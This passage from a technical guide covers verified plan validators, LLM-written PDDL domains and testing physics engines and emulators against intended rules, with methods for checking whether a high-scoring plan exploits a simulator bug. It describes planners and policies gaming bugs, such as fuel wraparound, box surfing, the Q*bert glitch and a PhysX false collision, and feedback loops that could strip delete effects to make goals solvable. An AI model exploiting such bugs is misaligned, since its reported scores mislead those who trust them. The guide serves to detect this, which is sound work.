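The confusion of names had not shown up in the competition problems, which suggests that such a bug can go unnoticed through years of ordinary use of a validator. Such a bug matters more if a program generates many candidate plans and keeps only those VAL accepts. The search then optimises against the validator as well as the model, so a plan can be kept because of a bug in either.

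*Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) extends the approach to actions that take time and can overlap. VAL requires a minimum gap between actions that affect each other, and if the user sets it too large, VAL rejects valid plans. The verified validator uses exact fractions and needs no such setting. It agreed with VAL on every test plan, and although it was slower, it never took more than a second.

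These validators can confirm a plan, but the corrected workshop has none, and a planner can be wrong when it reports that no plan exists. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) describes a verified method that exposed a leading planner wrongly reporting that some problems had no plan of a certain length. One solution is for the planner to supply a certificate, a proof of impossibility that a simpler program can check. Reservoir's *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning* presents such a checker, written and verified in Lean. The argument about the sum of *holds* facts and complete assemblies is an informal example of what a certificate must establish.

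None of this verification covers the model. A perfect validator would still accept a plan that builds two assemblies from one part if the domain file allowed it. Some of the validator may also be unverified. In both Isabelle projects, the researchers had to trust the parser that reads the PDDL files.

### Language models that write PDDL

Writing PDDL takes expertise, so researchers have tried having language models write it from plain English descriptions. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write 41 actions and then correct them. VAL's tools detected basic syntax errors, and people were mainly responsible for finding factual errors such as missing effects. A person would have had to find the fault in the workshop's *hand-over*, because its syntax is correct.

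More recent work also uses validators to give feedback on what the actions do. In *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026) had language models write domains for which a correct version already existed. They took plans known to work in the correct domain and replayed them in the generated one with VAL. If a precondition failed or a plan missed its goal, the language model received a message about it and tried again.

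This replay detects models that are too strict, but it cannot detect the duplicated part. The faulty *hand-over* deletes too little, so every fact that is true in the correct model is also true in the faulty one. If preconditions and goals only require facts to be true, every plan that works in the correct model also works in the faulty one, and VAL reports no problem.

The score that Oswald and colleagues used to evaluate the finished domains works in both directions:

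score = ½ × (share of correct plans that work in the generated model + share of the generated model's plans that work in the correct model)

Missing delete effects lower the second share. If 40 of 100 plans from the faulty workshop relied on a duplicated part, the second share would be 0.6 and the workshop's score would be ½ × (1 + 0.6) = 80%. This score was used for evaluation and was never given to the language models.

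They did receive another kind of feedback, based on landmarks, that can catch the error. A landmark is a set of actions, at least one of which must appear in every correct plan. In the workshop with a spare part in the store, every correct plan for two assemblies must include picking up the spare. The three-action exploit doesn't include this action, so it would trigger a message. However, the program computes the landmarks from the correct domain, so this feedback needs that domain as a reference, just as D-VAL does.

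Oswald and colleagues ran each method 20 times on each of eight domains. With gpt-5-mini, a small model from 2025, the average score was 54% without feedback and 64% to 72% with it, depending on the kind of feedback. The number of perfect scores rose from 17 out of 160 to between 27 and 35. A stronger model would probably do better, but even a perfect score covers only five problems per domain and at most a hundred plans for each.

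Feedback aimed only at making plans work can make a model less accurate. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* describes a system that turns error messages from a validator and a planner into small edits "toward executability". Suppose such a system started with a correct model of the workshop and the impossible goal of making two assemblies from one part. Removing the delete effect from *hand-over* is a very small edit that would make the goal achievable in the model. There is no report of this happening, but rewarding solvable problems does nothing to discourage it.

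*PDDLCoder* (2026) uses the plain-language description as its reference instead. A language model reads the description and the finished plan, but not the PDDL that another model wrote, and looks for steps that make no sense. In a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, for example, it can notice that a plan moves a ring while another lies on top of it. A reviewer like this could well object to a plan that builds two assemblies from one part. The reviewer can make mistakes, so its approval is weaker evidence than a proof, but it compares the plan with something other than the faulty PDDL file.

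### Proofs about code that runs differently

A more ambitious approach is to write the model in a language such as Lean and prove that it follows the rules. The proof applies to the model's logical definition, but the planner runs a compiled program. Two discoveries from 2026 show how the program can behave differently from the definition.

The first concerns a Lean function that extracts part of a text. In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security company Trail of Bits describes a request for a one-byte piece starting at an extremely large position. By the function's logical definition, the result is empty because the text ends long before that position, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Trail of Bits combined the two results into a proof that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the company then used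 it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

The false proof used native_decide, an option that lets a proof rely on the output of compiled code, so the fault was not in Lean's proof-checking kernel. Lean lists this reliance among the proof's assumptions on request, and a proof without the option would not have been affected. But a planner that used the function would run the compiled code anyway, so a correct theorem about the definition would not protect it. The bug was in every stable version up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety problem about three hours after the report and resolved the remaining mismatch within five days.

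The second discovery came from a test of lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents had written and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Claude, a language model, tested the library by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. The experimenter had removed the theorems and any sign that the code was verified to avoid discouraging Claude.

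In 105,823,818 runs, the fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found one in the Lean runtime, the C++ software underneath every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes of memory. If a file's stated size was 2^64 − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped round to 23. The delivery robot's fuel counter wrapped round to 255 in the same way. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes and could write far more than that into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the error.

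If a simulator writes outside its own memory, it also breaks host isolation, and no theorem about compression or robot parts rules that out. The fuzzers found another bug, in lean-zip's archive reader, a part of the library that had no proofs. The reader crashed when a small file listed its contents as several exabytes.

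## Testing physics engines and emulators against the intended rules

People test physics engines and emulators on selected cases because a program can rarely prove that these simulators are correct. A physics engine's intended rules are equations about continuous motion, which its code only approximates. An emulator's intended rules are whatever the original console does, including behaviour that the manufacturer never documented. Proof is sometimes possible for a symbolic model, because the model and its rules are both finite lists of facts and actions.

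Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether the code solves the stated equations correctly, from validation, which checks whether those equations fit the real world. An engine that ignores air resistance can pass verification and fail validation. In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, Erez, Tassa and Todorov make the same division between numerical errors and model errors. They set model errors aside because correcting them requires measuring a real system, which they consider generally harder than simulation. The tests that follow are verification tests because only verification compares T_code with T_spec.

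An engine cannot achieve the exact agreement that confinement to the specification requires, so the tester has to choose a tolerance ε and check that

|T_code(s, a) − T_spec(s, a)| ≤ ε.

Even a small ε can allow too much error, because a planner can repeat an error that raises its score. For example, the energy of the spring simulated with Euler's method grew by only 1% per step.

Proving such a bound for every state is usually infeasible because most systems of moving bodies have no formula for their exact motion, and contacts make velocities jump. Erez and colleagues note that the usual way of simulating contacts would require solving an NP-hard problem at every step. No fast general method is known for such problems, so engines solve an easier approximation.

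### Comparing an engine with exact solutions

Some motions do have exact solutions. A ball dropped from rest falls ½gt², which is 4.9 metres in the first second if g is 9.8. Many engines first update the velocity and then use the new velocity to move the body. After n steps of length h, with t = nh, such an engine puts the ball at a distance of

gh²·n(n + 1)/2 = ½gt² + ½gth.

The last term is the error. With a step of 0.01 seconds, it is 4.9 centimetres after one second.

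*Design of a Physics Abstraction Layer* (Boeing, 2009) includes this test in a comparison of seven physics engines. Boeing wrote one interface to all seven so that each engine received the same scenes. The engine versions he tested are long out of date, but most of the tests are still good.

| Test | What should happen | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a ball | It falls ½gt² | PhysX was closest; Newton had over 40 times the error of the method above |
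| Drop a ball 1 metre onto a box | It bounces to e² metres, where e is the set bounciness | True Axis was closest |
| Tilt a slope with a box on it | The box slides when the tangent of the angle exceeds the friction coefficient | Newton was closest, True Axis furthest off |
| Hang a chain of balls between two boxes | The links do not stretch | ODE was most accurate but slowest; Newton averaged 30 times the error of the others |
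| Drop 64 balls into a hollow pyramid | No ball passes through the walls | Balls fell through in PhysX, ODE and Tokamak |

The other two engines, Bullet and JigLib, passed the pyramid test at 100 steps per second, but Bullet failed it at 15. Boeing warned that PhysX and ODE might have passed if his interface had supplied the pyramid's surface differently. Anyone using such an interface would still have seen balls fall through walls, which is a reason to test the whole configuration and not only the engine.

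The Newton engine did badly in the first test because it slows moving bodies by design. This damping helps keep a simulation stable, and game developers may prefer it to accurate motion. But it is still an implementation artifact for a planner whose specified model is ordinary mechanics.

Boeing also stacked three balls exactly on top of one another. Real balls would topple, but all seven engines left them standing. He called this mathematically correct, since nothing in the simulation disturbed the perfect balance. The engines therefore passed verification but failed validation. A planner that built towers of balls in them would obey the specified equations, but its plans would fail in a real workshop.

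### Measuring how fast the error shrinks

An error at a single step size does not reveal a bug, because a correct approximation also has errors. The rate at which the error shrinks is more informative. A method of order p has an error of about C·h^p, where C depends on the problem but not on the step. Halving the step should therefore divide the error by 2^p. If E(h) is the measured error with step h, the observed order is

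p = log(E(h) / E(h/2)) / log 2.

For the falling ball, the error is 4.9 centimetres with a step of 0.01 seconds and 2.45 centimetres with a step of 0.005 seconds. Halving the step halves the error, so the observed order is 1, as it should be for this method.

Now suppose a programmer wants a second-order method called velocity Verlet. If a is the acceleration at the old position and a′ the acceleration at the new one, the update is

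x′ = x + hv + ½h²a

v′ = v + ½h(a + a′).

The programmer forgets to recalculate the acceleration and uses a in place of a′. A test with a mass on a spring reveals this mistake, but dropping a ball does not, because gravity gives the ball the same acceleration everywhere. If the mass has an acceleration of −x and is released from rest at x = 1, its exact position after one second is cos(1), or about 0.5403.

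| Step h | Error, correct code | Observed order | Error, faulty code | Observed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000351 | | 0.00693 | |
| 0.05 | 0.0000877 | 2.00 | 0.00361 | 0.94 |
| 0.025 | 0.0000219 | 2.00 | 0.00184 | 0.97 |

The faulty code's error is only 1.3% at the largest step size, and it shrinks with smaller steps. Someone who checked only that the error shrinks would approve the code. The observed order of convergence exposes the bug because it is close to 1 instead of 2.

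The steps must be small enough for the formula to apply, but not so small that rounding errors dominate. Contacts need a separate test. Erez and colleagues explain that the contact methods in all five engines they compared rely on first-order Euler integration. A scene with collisions can therefore show an order of 1 even if the code for smooth motion is correct and of order 2.

A walking robot's motion has no exact solution to compare a simulation with, so Erez and colleagues ran each engine with a time step of 1/64 of a millisecond and used the result as that engine's reference. They then restarted the engine from points along this path with steps of up to 32 milliseconds and measured how far it strayed from the reference. They kept these runs short because, in a nearly chaotic system, a small early difference can grow large without any further error. MuJoCo, which they develop, did best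 on the robotics tests, while engines made for games did best on a pile of falling capsules.

This method compares an engine only with itself. Erez and colleagues mention that Havok and PhysX left out Coriolis forces, which affect rotating bodies, to make simulations more stable. As the time step shrinks, such an engine converges to a precise solution of the wrong equations and still scores well on the test.

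### Testing momentum and energy

Checking conserved quantities can catch errors of this kind without an exact solution. The total momentum of a group of bodies stays constant if nothing outside pushes on them, and their energy stays constant if there are also no motors or friction. Erez and colleagues, for example, simulated a chain of five bodies with frictionless hinges. The tip follows a complicated path, but the chain's total kinetic energy and angular momentum should never change.

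Most robots have motors and friction, so their energy does change. A tester can then use a one-sided rule, where W is the work done by motors and other outside forces:

E_after − E_before ≤ W + tolerance.

Friction can lower the energy without breaking the rule, but an engine that creates energy will break it.

Testing several conserved quantities is useful because a bug can leave one of them unchanged. Suppose a 1-kilogram ball moving at 1 metre per second hits an identical ball at rest in a perfectly elastic collision. The first ball should stop and the second should leave at 1 metre per second. If the engine applies the collision impulse twice, the first ball bounces back at 1 metre per second and the second leaves at 2. The total momentum is still correct, at −1 + 2 = 1, but the kinetic energy has risen from 0.5 to 2.5 joules.

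### PHYFU: mutated starts and wrong gradients

*PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) describes an automated tester for physics engines that calculate gradients as well as motion. A gradient indicates how the final state would change if the starting state changed slightly. Some planners use gradients to improve a plan, but those that only sample action sequences need just the forward simulation.

PHYFU relies on a less familiar law than conservation of energy: under the same outside forces, two different starting states cannot lead to the same final state. The law holds for deterministic, non-chaotic systems without friction. With friction it can fail, since two pucks that start at different speeds may come to rest at the same spot. A test proceeds as follows:

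1. Start from a state known to be valid, run the engine with random forces, and save the states it passes through.
2. Take a saved state and make a copy with slightly different positions and velocities.
3. Simulate both with the same forces, and measure the distance between their final states.
4. Use the engine's gradients to adjust the copy's starting state so that this distance shrinks. Repeat until the distance is nearly zero or the iterations run out.

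Correct gradients should lead the copy back to the original start, where the distance is zero. If the distance stays large, PHYFU reports a gradient error. If the final states nearly coincide but the starting states still clearly differ, it reports an error in the forward simulation.

The saved states matter because randomly chosen states are often impossible. When Xiao and colleagues chose the angles of a robot arm at random, over 70% of the resulting states were visibly invalid, for instance with the palm inside a hard surface. Google's physics engine Brax simulated such states without giving a warning.

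Xiao and colleagues also tested NVIDIA's Warp, Taichi Graphics' Taichi, and Stanford's Nimble. Each engine simulated bouncing balls and one more complicated system, such as a robot arm or a soft body. Of 80,000 inputs, 5,932 (about 7%) triggered an error. The researchers saw no obvious fault in 341 of these and treated them as possible false alarms, which can arise because people set the tolerances by hand. Another 23 inputs made Taichi access invalid memory on the graphics processor, which could also threaten host isolation.

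Many inputs can trigger the same bug, so there are far fewer bugs than inputs that trigger them. By the time they published, Xiao and colleagues had traced seven bugs with the developers' help, and the developers had fixed two. Nimble applied the push of a collision twice when several objects collided at once. Xiao and colleagues say this doubled the system's total momentum, although in the two-ball example only the energy would reveal the error. Taichi's compiler produced correct code for the motion but wrong code for some gradients, and Warp sometimes set gradients to zero when it reused stored programs.

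Brax registered contacts only at the end of a time step, even if two objects had touched earlier. A user had already complained that this spoiled an agent's training, and the developers called it "definitely one of the big problems plaguing most simulators". Whether it counts as a bug or a crude approximation, it gives a planner a wrong prediction.

PHYFU cannot replace the simpler tests. If an engine used half the correct gravity, different starting states would still lead to different final states, and the gradients would still lead back to the original starting state. PHYFU would report no error, but a drop test would reveal it because a ball would fall 2.45 metres in the first second instead of 4.9.

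### A false collision in PhysX

Engines in current use still have faults that affect results. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, audited simulated benchmarks for trained robot policies. In one task, a policy placed a can in a basket and let go. In a single 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, though the robot was not touching it. The can weighed 10 grams and gained 2.4 joules, so the one-sided energy rule would have caught the fault.

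In the cases that Zhou and colleagues traced, PhysX typically reported that the can overlapped the basket's wall by about 21.5 millimetres, when the two surfaces were typically 15 millimetres apart. PhysX removed the supposed overlap in one 4-millisecond step, which takes a speed of about 5.4 metres per second.

The cause was a fixed threshold in the collision code. PhysX 5.3.1 treated a triangle in its distance calculation as too thin to have an area if

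|ab × ac|² ≤ 2^−23,

where ab and ac are two sides of the triangle in metres. Since |ab × ac| is twice the area, this dismissed every triangle smaller than about 1.7 square centimetres, and small pieces of a thin wall fell below that limit. Version 5.4.0 lowered the limit to about 0.06 square millimetres. Zhou and colleagues fed recorded positions to the collision code outside the simulator. The old threshold reproduced all 20 false contacts and the new one produced none, while four real contacts kept their correct depth.

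Across five tasks with containers, one policy succeeded in 98 of 100 attempts with the repaired engine and 89 with the original. The bug mostly hurt the policies, but in the main audit it also occurred in 19 of this policy's successful attempts. Some of these succeeded because the can flew up and landed back in the basket. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the 19 attempts with the ejection slowed down, 10 failed. The study tested no planners, but a planner could have exploited these lucky landings.

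A video shows the can flying but not what launched it, because the error happens between two frames. Automatic detectors that rely on video have other difficulties too. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, collected 500 game clips with physics failures and 500 without. About 40% of the failures involved gravity, such as a police car hovering over a street, though that share reflects what people notice and post online. The best detector classified 69.2% of clips correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. Newer models may do better, but a tester with access to the engine can record every step instead of relying on video.

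### Comparing versions and engines

Differential testing runs the same inputs through two implementations and looks for disagreement. Xiao and colleagues considered comparing physics engines this way and decided against it. Two engines may use different equations for the same elastic material, or different methods of advancing time, only one of which loses energy. Their results can then differ even if neither has a bug.

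Two releases of the same simulator are easier to compare. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) compares 350 pairs of releases of gym, gymnasium and MuJoCo's programming interface, all widely used for training agents. Both releases in each pair received the same starting states and actions. The results matched to the last bit in the 275 pairs that involved simple control problems. The other 75 pairs used MuJoCo, and in the four non-chaotic environments the differences were at most 9.1 × 10^−15, which is typical of a recompiled program that adds numbers in a different order.

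A comparison of two releases found no change in the physics, but it uncovered an inconsistency of about 6 × 10^−9 in what MuJoCo environments return to an agent, which was too small to affect scores. This kind of comparison detects only changes, so it would miss a bug present in both releases.

### Testing an emulator

A console is a digital machine, so an emulator can match it exactly and a tester doesn't need to allow a margin of error. The difficulty is finding out what the console does. The Atari 2600 uses a version of the 6502 processor, which has a decimal mode that stores two decimal digits in each byte. Games can use this mode to keep score. If a program adds 1 to 99 in this mode, the byte becomes 00 and the processor sets a carry flag to show that the number has rolled over.

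The processor also has a zero flag, which normally indicates that a result is zero. The manufacturer documents this flag as not valid after a decimal addition. On the original chip, the flag follows the ordinary binary sum, which is not zero here, so it stays off even though the byte reads 00. A programmer relying on common sense would make the emulator turn it on. A game that checked the flag would then behave differently in the emulator than on the console.

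To settle how an emulator should behave, a developer writes a small test program that performs an operation, stores the result and displays it or a checksum. The program's output on a real console is the expected answer, and the emulator must produce the same output. A test can cover every possible input to a single instruction. For example, an addition takes two bytes and a carry flag, in binary or decimal mode, which gives 256 × 256 × 2 × 2 = 262,144 cases.

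The whole console has too many possible states to test exhaustively. Its 128 bytes of working memory alone have 2^1024 possible contents, or about 10^308. Its chips also have to stay in step. The processor gets 76 cycles for each line of the picture, and some instructions take an extra cycle depending on where their data is stored. An emulator that omits this cycle may calculate every value correctly but change the picture or read the joystick at the wrong moment. Test programs can detect the missing cycle by running an instruction many times and reading the console's timer.

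To check a whole game, a tester can play the same recorded inputs on two emulators, starting from identical memory, and compare the memory after every frame. At the first frame that differs, the tester repeats the comparison instruction by instruction to find the operation that the emulators handle differently. A test program run on a real console can then show which emulator is right.

Agreement between emulators is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with the console. If two developers copied the same faulty code, or made the same wrong guess about the zero flag, their emulators will agree and both be wrong. Even an emulator that matches the console exactly will reproduce the game's own bugs, including any in the Q\*bert port.

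### Ordinary states and profitable ones

All these tests cover only a sample of states. The state of a robot arm with seven joints consists of at least 14 numbers, an angle and a speed for each joint. Ten values for each number give 10^14 combinations, which would take about three years to test at a million per second.

The sample also tends to come from ordinary use. Zhou and colleagues ran one policy on 39 other tasks, and it succeeded in 719 of 780 attempts with the repaired engine and 721 with the original. A test suite of those tasks would not have revealed the false collisions. A planner would use thin walls and small objects more often than ordinary use does if they raised its score.

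PHYFU guides its tests by favouring saved states far from those that have caused no error, which increased the number of errors found by 13% to 195%. Some of the bugs required several objects to collide at once, which random tests rarely produced. But PHYFU checks for any violation of its law, whether or not it would benefit a planner.

A tester can sample states closer to those the planner will use by saving them from its highest-scoring plans, including plans it rejected. The energy and step-size tests can then start from those states, using the planner's engine version and settings. The tester should also add extreme cases, including the fastest joint speeds, the smallest objects, and several contacts in one step. An agent rewarded for causing errors can extend the search. After each repair, the tester has to run the planner again and collect new states, because the planner may now reach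 states that nobody has tested.

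## Checking a finished plan for reliance on a bug

Testing an engine reduces the number of bugs a planner can find, but it doesn't show whether a particular plan uses one. When a plan scores far better than anyone expected, the person who must vouch for it can run the checks below in order, from least to most work, and stop as soon as one explains the score.

The tester first saves the start state, the random seed, the list of actions, the simulator's version and settings, and the state after every step. The tester then runs the plan again with nothing changed. If the score differs, the simulator depends on something outside its inputs. The tester has to fix that before going on, because every later check compares one run with another. A validator such as VAL can do this run for a symbolic plan, but only against the domain file that the planner used.

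### Scan the recorded states

The check that takes the least compute is a short program that tests each saved state against the model's invariants, with no further simulation. With ten invariants, a 1,000-step plan needs 10,000 comparisons, which take well under a second.

Rules about changes between states often catch more exploits than rules about single states. A test for negative fuel misses the delivery robot's exploit, but the rule "fuel rises only when the robot fills up at the pump" catches it at the third move, when the reading goes from 0 to 255. The one-sided energy rule is the equivalent for a physics engine.

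The scan should also look for infinities, NaN values and jumps across nearly the whole range of a number format, and collect the engine's warnings. MuJoCo logged a warning when the cartwheeling cheetahs broke its simulation, but a program that discards the log would show only a high score. Recording every internal step, not only the state after each action, helps because a wrapper that holds an action for four frames can hide a violation that begins and ends within them.

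A clean scan rules out only the violations that someone thought to list. The tester can also compare the score with any known limit. The designer of the delivery task had worked out that no legal plan could score more than 11, so a score of 16 was proof of a fault before anyone checked the states.

### Replay with a smaller time step

If a plan relies on the engine's approximations, its advantage should change when the approximations improve. The tester therefore halves the time step and replays the same actions. Each action must last as long as before in simulated time, so a plan of 1,000 actions at 0.01 seconds each becomes 2,000 steps of 0.005 seconds, with each action used for two consecutive steps. Any penalty that the wrapper applies per step must also be halved.

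The spring simulated with Euler's method gains energy that a real spring would not, which is an example of what to look for in a finished plan. The table gives the growth over ten simulated seconds for a fast spring and a slow one.

| Step h | Number of steps | Energy multiplied by, ω = 10 | Energy multiplied by, ω = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 21,000 | 1.105 |
| 0.005 | 2,000 | 147 | 1.051 |
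| 0.0025 | 4,000 | 12 | 1.025 |
| 0.00125 | 8,000 | 3.5 | 1.013 |

Halving the time step from 0.01 to 0.005 removes more than 99% of the fast spring's energy. The spring, the starting position and the simulated time are the same in both runs, so that energy came from the integrator. The slow spring's energy barely changes, so a plan that relied on the slow spring would keep most of its score.

The remaining factor of 147 is false too, and the two runs together are enough to show it. The growth is roughly e^(T·h·ω²), so its logarithm is proportional to h. The logarithms of the two factors are 9.95 and 4.99. Extending the straight line through them to a step of zero gives

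2 × 4.99 − 9.95 ≈ 0.04,

and e^0.04 is about 1.04. The estimate for a perfect integrator is therefore almost no growth at all. If a motor had really driven the spring, the line would have ended well above zero.

Shortening the time step may make an exploit stronger instead of weaker. In the PhysX fault, the engine removed a false overlap within a single time step. If it still did so with a step half as long, it would have to push the can out twice as fast. A large change in the plan's result, in either direction, is therefore a reason to look closer.

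Rerunning a plan at half the time step doesn't catch every exploit. Box surfing was possible because the simulator didn't check whether the seekers were on the ground, so they could have ridden their boxes at any step size. The test can also flag a valid plan. Some engines define contact settings per step, so halving the step makes surfaces stiffer or softer unless the tester rescales those settings.

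### Replay from slightly changed starts

An exploit may depend on an exact coincidence, such as two corners of a body touching at a certain angle. Shifting the starting position by a tenth of a millimetre, or by the error of the real sensors, can break it. For example, the Q\*bert network's million-point trick usually failed when the number of idle actions at the start changed.

Other exploits still work when the starting conditions change. The delivery robot reaches the customer for 16 points whether it starts with zero, one, two or three units of fuel, because the code never checks the fuel level. Some plans fail after a small change even though they don't rely on a bug. For example, a fixed list of movements that puts a peg into a tight hole will miss if the peg starts slightly to one side.

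Contacts make a plan diverge even when it doesn't rely on a bug. Suppose balls 5 centimetres across roll about a metre between collisions. If a ball is off course by a small distance δ when it hits another nearly head-on, the line between their centres turns by about δ/0.05 radians. After rolling a metre, the second ball is off by about 20δ. Seven such collisions multiply the error by 20^7, or about 1.3 billion, so an error of one nanometre would grow to more than a metre. Rounding alone can produce the initial error, and halving the time step, moving the start or changing the engine also produces one.

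For this reason it is a mistake to replay the plan once and compare the two paths. The tester should compare average scores over many replays, each from a slightly different start. If the scores in the two sets have standard deviations s_A and s_B, the difference between their averages has a standard error of

√(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B).

Suppose a suspicious plan averages 80 points over 100 replays with the original time step and 35 over 100 replays with half the step, with a standard deviation of 20 in each set. The standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, so the 45-point drop is about 16 standard errors. Suppose a human-written plan known to be legal falls from 62 to 58 in the same test. That drop is only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance. Halving the step may have completely changed the individual paths of both plans, but only the suspicious plan's average score dropped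 sharply.

The averages should come from replays, not the planner's reported score. If tiny changes in the starting state change the score, the best of a million plans owes part of its score to luck, so its average will be lower than its reported score even in a simulator without bugs.

### Replay in an independent implementation

The checks so far use the planner's own simulator, so they can miss a rule that the simulator gets wrong everywhere. A second simulator, written separately from the same rules, may get that rule right. This check takes much more work, because someone has to find or write the second simulator and build the same scene in it.

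Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, tested how well behaviour learned in one physics engine carries over to another. Their agents were trained policies, not planners. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart (cartpole), balancing one pendulum or two linked pendulums upright, and moving a simulated cheetah or four-legged "ant". Cartpole had versions in the engines Bullet and ODE, and a third that used equations written directly into OpenAI Gym, a toolkit for training agents. The other tasks had versions in Bullet and MuJoCo.

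The researchers used at least two learning algorithms on each task. For each algorithm and each version of the task, they trained 100 policies that differed only in the random seed, then ran every policy 100 times in every version. The table gives average scores for some combinations, with a maximum of 200 for cartpole and the single pendulum.

| Task and algorithm | Trained in | Score there | Score elsewhere |
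|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, PPO | Bullet | 195 | 26 in Gym, 13 in ODE |
| Cartpole, PPO | ODE | 195 | 118 in Gym, 23 in Bullet |
| Pendulum, TD3 | Bullet | 182 | 2 in MuJoCo |
| Pendulum, TD3 | MuJoCo | 199 | 112 in Bullet |
| Double pendulum, PPO | Bullet | 1,855 | 95 in MuJoCo |
| Double pendulum, PPO | MuJoCo | 1,709 | 1,141 in Bullet |
| Ant, TD3 | Bullet | 2,012 | −1,407 in MuJoCo |
| Ant, TD3 | MuJoCo | 600 | 345 in Bullet |

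Policies trained in Bullet almost always failed elsewhere, while those trained in MuJoCo often kept more than half of their score in Bullet. Transfer also varied with the seed. Most of the ODE-trained PPO policies for cartpole scored close to 200 in Gym, but failures among the others pulled the average down to 118. The cheetah results are weak evidence about transfer, because those policies mostly had negative scores even in the engine they were trained in.

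Nobody suspected these policies of exploiting a bug. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro think the most likely cause is that the engines implement the dynamics differently. They had expected the ant to fail in MuJoCo because most of the variables in the Bullet version are dummies. A plan's failure in a second engine is therefore weak evidence of an exploit unless a plan known to be legal still works there. False alarms may be worse for planners, because a fixed list of actions, unlike a policy, can't observe an error and correct it.

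Robot developers now routinely test a policy in a second simulator before trying it on hardware. Humanoid-Gym, a toolkit from 2024, trains walking policies in NVIDIA's Isaac Gym and lets developers run them in MuJoCo. The 2026 audit by Zhou and colleagues used a more similar pair of simulators, two versions of PhysX that differed in how they treated thin triangles. When a policy fails in only one of two such versions, the failure has far fewer possible explanations than a failure in a different engine.

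### Find the step where the results part

Two complete replays drift apart even if neither simulator has a bug, so the tester compares them one step at a time. For each step of the suspicious plan, both simulators start from the same recorded state and take the same action:

d_t = |T_A(s_(t−1), a_t) − T_B(s_(t−1), a_t)|

T_A is the planner's simulator and T_B is the independent one. Both restart from the recorded path at every step, so differences from earlier steps cannot accumulate.

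A missing check or a false collision appears as a sudden jump in d_t. For the delivery robot, the two simulators agree on the first two moves. On the third, the planner's code gives (5, 255) and a correct program gives (4, 0), so the bug is in how the code handles a move on an empty tank. The spring shows no such jump because Euler's method adds 1% to the energy at every step. The tester can detect errors like this by adding up the signed energy differences and checking whether nearly all of them have the same sign.

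If simulators give different results for the same plan, at least one of them is wrong. To find out which, the tester needs the written rules, a calculation by hand or a measurement on the real system.

Even then, the fault may not affect the score, so the final test is to correct the faulty step and see whether the score changes. The tester puts in the right next state, (4, 0), and lets the original simulator continue. The last move takes the robot to cell 5, short of the customer, and the score is −4 instead of 16. Zhou and colleagues did a similar test when they slowed down the thrown can in their replays, and found that nine of the 19 successes did not need the bug.

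The following table applies the checks to exploits from earlier sections. Most entries are inferences from how each exploit works. Only the delivery robot used a planner in the strict sense. Sims's swimmers, which exploited the same error as the spring, came from evolution, and the last three rows involve trained policies.

| Exploit | Scan of states | Smaller time step | Changed starts | Second implementation |
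|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot drives on an empty tank | Finds it, given a rule about when fuel may rise | Does not apply | Misses it | Finds it if the fuel check is there |
| Spring gains energy | Finds it with the energy rule | Finds it | Misses it | Finds it unless the method is the same |
| PhysX throws a can | Finds it with the energy rule | Throw may get stronger | May find it | Version 5.4.0 finds it |
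| Seekers ride on boxes | Finds it, given a rule about ground contact | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it if the wrapper is the same |
| Q\*bert's pyramid keeps blinking | Finds it, given a limit on points per level | Does not apply | Finds it in 22 of 30 games | A real console has the same glitch |

The entries in the last column depend on which layer the tester replaces. For example, the hide-and-seek agents could still box surf in Bullet instead of MuJoCo if the same wrapper applied the same force to agents in mid-air.

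### Separately written programs fail together

A second implementation helps most if it fails on different inputs from the first. Engineers proposed having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions together, and accepting the majority's answer. Estimates of this method's reliability assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested that assumption in the mid-1980s.

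Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor, and produced 241 results for every input. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another, heavily tested program.

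Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Many of the shared mistakes had little to do with where the students worked. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two versions would be expected to share less than one.

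More than one programmer made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at one point between the other two is either 0 or 180 degrees, and the programmers forgot the 180-degree case. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed whenever the second did. Four programmers made a different mistake by comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. Changing an angle from 0 to 0.001 radians changes its cosine by only 0.0000005, which limited-precision arithmetic can miss.

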